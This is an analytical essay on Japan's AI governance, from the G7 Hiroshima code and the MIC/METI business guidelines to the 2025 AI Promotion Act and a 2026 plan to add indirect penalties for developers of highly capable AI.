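Japan worked on the G7 texts and its own guidelines at the same time. Five days after the Hiroshima summit, the AI Strategy Council called for revised guidelines and asked officials to take the G7's timetable into account. According to a 2024 MIC presentation, the council discussed both projects at its meetings in September, November and December 2023. The ministries published their draft guidelines that December, the same month the G7 completed its framework.

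In the final text, MIC and METI reproduced the G7's principles almost word for word as the twelve items on advanced AI, and put the code's additional detail in the chapter for developers. The G7 wrote its code for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, but the ministries also asked companies that provide or use such systems to follow the items that fit their role.

An international code that Japan had helped to write thus became its domestic standard, though it still had no legal force. The ministries present consistency with international principles as one of the guidelines' basic aims. This consistency supports the guidelines less than it seems to, because the ministries had helped to shape some of those principles, although the other G7 members had also agreed to them.

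The G7's items add little for the applicant whom the retail chain's hiring tool marked down. The G7 code does not cover the tool because it is an ordinary ranking model. The code includes harmful bias among the risks that developers should test for, but *The Gender Code* (2025) notes that neither the G7 code nor the guiding principles mention gender. The Japanese guidelines mention gender under the general principle of fairness, which applies to every kind of AI system.

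## The AI Promotion Act and the plan to add penalties

In May 2024, a month after MIC and METI published the AI Guidelines for Business, the government's AI Strategy Team considered in *On the Approach to AI Regulation* (2024) when Japan might also need binding law. The team was responding to critics who had questioned whether voluntary rules would reduce risks enough and whether fair competition required regulation.

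The team cited agile governance to explain why Japan had relied on soft law in the form of guidelines. Companies and academics had argued that statutes cannot properly control companies in a field that moves as fast as AI, and that a method of constant revision works better. METI's study group, however, had meant the method to reform statutes too.

The team then described an approach close to the study group's original idea under another name, "co-regulation". A statute would set basic duties on risk and disclosure, and a specialist body would work out the details with companies. The team had in mind for this role the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government had set up that February to develop methods for testing AI.

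The team suggested considering such a statute only for developers of large, high-impact models, partly because the companies that later provide or use a model struggle to manage its risks. Existing sector laws would cover dangerous uses such as medical devices, and guidelines would cover low-risk AI. The team also warned that regulators who do not understand opaque systems can become captive to the companies they regulate.

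The AI Strategy Team reported no plans to change the law on hiring. Labour law already prohibits several kinds of discrimination. The team also described employers that use AI to screen video interviews but have a person check the rejections. It accepted that Japan would need to consider new rules if AI replaced human judgement.

### A statute without penalties

The AI Strategy Council and a new study group on AI regulation took up the question in July 2024. Their *Interim Report* (2025) acknowledged that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but said that such rules take time to define and can hold back a field. They thought Japanese companies, which take compliance seriously, might delay new services more than a law required. Guidelines are quicker to change but depend on companies' willingness to follow them.

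The Act is based on a middle course proposed by the council and study group. They thought a statute could influence companies by stating their duties, even without penalties. They recommended combining existing laws with guidelines and regulating only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily. But they wanted a law to establish central leadership and let the government ask companies for information, since it could not otherwise learn what the companies were doing.

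The report also cited an international KPMG survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. Only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries. These results weaken METI's 2021 case, which relied mainly on industry opinion, but they do not show that the public wanted penalties.

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba ordered a bill on 26 December 2024, according to Jiji Press (2024). The public consultation on the draft report opened the next day and ran for about four weeks. *Results of the Consultation on the Draft Interim Report* (2025) records 4,557 opinions, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and the rest from 38 organisations. The organisations included associations of newspapers, record companies and consumer advisers. The final report kept the draft's central recommendation to limit regulation to matters that voluntary action could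 not address.

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. These are the provisions that matter most for AI governance:

| Provision | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Companies that use AI in their business | Cooperate with national and local government measures |
| Article 13 | The state | Prepare guidance in line with international norms |
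| Article 16 | The state | Gather information, analyse infringements of people's rights, and give guidance and advice |
| Headquarters | The prime minister and all other ministers | Lead AI policy and prepare a Basic Plan |
| Review clause | The government | Examine how the Act is working and take any necessary measures |

None of these provisions carries a penalty. The Act is hard law, but it mostly sets out what the state should do. A company's duty to cooperate is only as demanding as the measures it covers, and many of those are voluntary.

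The Act also does not require companies to follow METI's cycle. The retail chain does not have to compare its hiring tool with any goals, keep records or bring in outsiders. If the tool treats applicants unfairly, officials can use Article 16 to investigate and advise the chain, but not to order it to stop.

### What remained of METI's approach

The Act moved leadership of AI policy to the Cabinet, while METI and MIC kept the business guidelines. The new headquarters was concerned with more than how companies manage risk. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy to be added to the Basic Plan by the following summer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Towards a Revision of the AI Basic Plan* (2026).

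The December 2025 plan included agility among its principles, and Takaichi cited the speed of change in AI as her reason for expanding the plan so soon. Working groups met from February 2026, and the government had a revised draft ready for comment by June. That is quick for a national plan, but METI's method also depended on outsiders having a real part in revision. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in its *Opinion on the Draft AI Basic Plan* (2026) that the consultation lasted less than a week, and asked for about a month.

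The association had made the same complaint about the Article 13 guidance, which the government issued in December 2025. The *Interim Report* had proposed basing this guidance on the Hiroshima AI Process and using it to encourage voluntary action. Suggested topics included reducing inappropriate output, sharing information about risks and being suitably open about training data. Article 13 requires the state to prepare the guidance but does not require companies to follow it.

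Some of the people involved in METI's programme are also working on the Act. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, was vice-chair of METI's study group on governance, according to METI's *Minutes of the 19th Meeting of the Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0* (2023). He now chairs the Cabinet Office working group that is revising the Act.

Another member of METI's group, the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai, sits on the government's regulatory reform council. In June 2026, he and six other council members called for rules to be revised constantly and rapidly, and to set required results instead of detailed specifications (Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues, 2026, *Opinion on Regulatory and Institutional Reform for the AI Era*). They added that reform should include new or stricter rules where the risk warrants them. This position is closer to the METI study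 group's proposals than that of the AI Strategy Team, which used agile governance to argue for soft law.

### Companies that did not cooperate

The working group first met on 28 October 2026, less than 14 months after the Act took full effect. In an outline dated 18 November, it reported that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. The outline does not identify the companies or the inquiries, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

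This is the best available evidence on whether a duty without penalties works, but it is limited. One company may have ignored a minor questionnaire, or several large developers may have withheld test results. Either way, the statutory duty did not always secure the information hoped for in the *Interim Report*.

Members of the working group found other gaps, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the minutes, which do not name the speakers. One said that voluntary information gathering worked only in some areas and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that Article 16 covers rights that have already been infringed, and asked whether the government could demand a report when harm was only likely. A further comment was that sector laws apply close to the point of use and do not cover the development and testing of models.

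Three of the group's seven members had raised this last problem before. In February 2024 Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, both lawyers, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, helped write *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI*, a proposal for a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. They and their colleagues asked whether the most advanced models needed a law of their own. Their diagram of existing rules showed sector laws for providers and users, but none for developers.

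### Which AI the new duties would cover

On 11 November officials gave the working group a four-box grid that divided AI by capability and risks by type. They saw a strong need for binding rules in only one box, the one combining highly capable AI with certain specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three. The AI Strategy Team had used much the same division in 2024.

A week later, the outline described the specified risks as serious social disruption caused by AI that behaves unexpectedly or that people misuse, for example in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It described a cross-sector law on all AI risks as "not appropriate", rejected regulating AI development and use as such, and stated that the national policy of promoting both did not need to change.

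The new rules would cover a service if its AI could play a central part in causing such harm and enough people in Japan used it. The group is considering an exemption for services that carry little risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

The outline gives no figure for capability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations, while California and some other American states use a threshold of 10^26 in their laws. One member of the Japanese group expected that the computing power needed would fall, and wanted tests of what models can do. The AI Strategy Team had made a similar point in 2024. Tests would be a better guide to danger, but a developer can calculate its computing power in advance and may not know what a test will show. Members also warned that companies would become overcautious if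 they could not tell whether the law applied to them.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill, which the government intends to complete soon and submit to parliament. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) suggests that the bill is aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Kyodo report carried by Sina (2026), it would require companies that develop and operate highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious accidents.

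### From incident to penalty

Suppose a foreign company's chatbot, widely used in Japan, helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Under the November outline, the case could go through these steps:

1. The company reports the serious harm to the government. Officials can also demand information themselves, including when harm has not yet happened but seems likely.
2. If the company's safety measures are inadequate, the government recommends what it should do.
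3. If necessary, the government orders the company to act.
4. The company faces a penalty if it breaks its reporting duty or disobeys the order.

The working group calls this an indirect penalty because a company that neglected its safeguards would break the law but would not be penalised for that alone. The outline is not entirely consistent about when penalties start. Its list of provisions mentions reports and orders, but elsewhere it describes penalising companies that do not follow a recommendation. It also does not specify the type of penalty or the maximum. The comparable maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million in the EU, and $1 million in California.

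An indirect penalty suits a technology that changes quickly because Parliament does not have to define every safe practice in advance. Officials can tell a company what they want from it once they know the facts, and the company gets a chance to correct its mistakes.

However, the penalty does little to prevent the first accident. A company could save money on safeguards, report the hospital attack promptly, obey every order and pay nothing under these provisions. METI's study group had wanted sanctions severe enough to make companies spend properly on prevention. At the October meeting, working group members also raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety was at stake, but the November outline used indirect penalties instead.

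### Foreign developers and companies that use their models

The outline says that foreign services should "naturally" come under the rules if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. Enforcing this will be harder. The *Interim Report* had suggested working through a foreign company's Japanese branch or representative, but some companies have neither. Members of the working group worried that domestic companies would then carry most of the burden. They also asked what to do about open-weight models whose developers are unknown, since anyone can download and run them.

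Many Japanese companies build products on models from other developers. The working group thinks the original provider should be responsible for making the model safe, and is reluctant to impose the same duties on a company that only uses a model the law already covers. This avoids duplicate work, and the original provider usually knows the model best. But a company can add new dangers, for instance by connecting a safe chatbot to a system that controls machinery. If the law exempts such companies entirely, only sector laws and guidelines will cover those dangers.

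The retail chain's hiring tool would almost certainly fall outside the new duties, because it does one narrow job and cannot help anyone build a weapon. Even if the software firm rebuilt the tool on a large language model, the model's developer would have duties concerning cyberattacks and terrorism, but none concerning how the tool ranks women. The rejected applicant would still depend on labour law, data protection law and the voluntary guidelines.

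### What developers asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. The Cabinet Office published papers from four of them and withheld those of OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI. Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised three of the published papers.

Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models, including binding duties to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. It also wanted a single evaluation and report to be valid in several countries, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty. This would save developers work, but the OECD does not check those reports, so unless the government had its own power to question them, the legal duty would be no stricter than voluntary reporting.

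Google advised against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted incident reporting to align with existing cybersecurity reporting and to be limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. The outline goes further, because it would let officials demand information when harm was only likely. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, whatever its size or country and whether or not its models were open.

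SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, was more concerned about trade secrets and foreign competition. It asked the government to request only necessary information and to make the rules equally effective for companies and servers abroad.

These answers match the companies' interests. Anthropic already publishes safety reports, so a requirement to publish them would burden it less than a rival that does not. Google would avoid having to satisfy officials before each release, and SB Intuitions competes with much larger foreign developers. The outline includes several points that companies had requested, among them protection for trade secrets, consistency with foreign rules and coverage of foreign providers.

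### What is left of the 2021 argument

METI's experts argued in 2021 that law struggles to keep pace with AI. The evidence since then is mixed. The working group went from its first meeting to the outline of a bill in a month, and held one of its three November meetings, on 18 November, by circulating papers. But the outline left the capability threshold for later, and that may be the hardest part to write and the quickest to go out of date. The experts' objection to detailed rules of conduct has held up better, since the plan sets a general duty to make AI safe and leaves officials to ask for particular measures when they see a problem.

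The experts had also relied on companies to inform consumers voluntarily. Some companies' refusal to cooperate with the government in 2026 weakens this part of the argument considerably, because a company that will not answer officials acting under a statute is unlikely to be more open with a job applicant.

Industry opinion has changed less than Anthropic's position might suggest. Anthropic wanted binding rules only for a small group of developers that includes itself. Like the companies the experts cited in 2021, it did not ask for binding rules for every use of AI. Those who accept industry opposition as a reason against AI legislation can therefore still cite it against a general law, but no longer against a narrow one.

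The experts' strongest point is that binding rules should address particular uses. This works for face recognition but less well for a general model, because people may use the same model to write a company's software or to help attack a hospital. The working group therefore proposes duties for the model's provider, while keeping the experts' preference for existing law and guidelines elsewhere.

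The guidelines will therefore still have to deal with most AI risks, including unfair hiring. A separate group of experts has been reviewing the risk section of the AI Guidelines for Business since August 2026. According to *AI Risk Review Group Moves Towards a Draft Classification* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), the group moved from a list of risks to a draft classification and then to basic principles in three meetings. The officials' papers for all three meetings remain unpublished, so outsiders will find it hard to comment before the group finishes.
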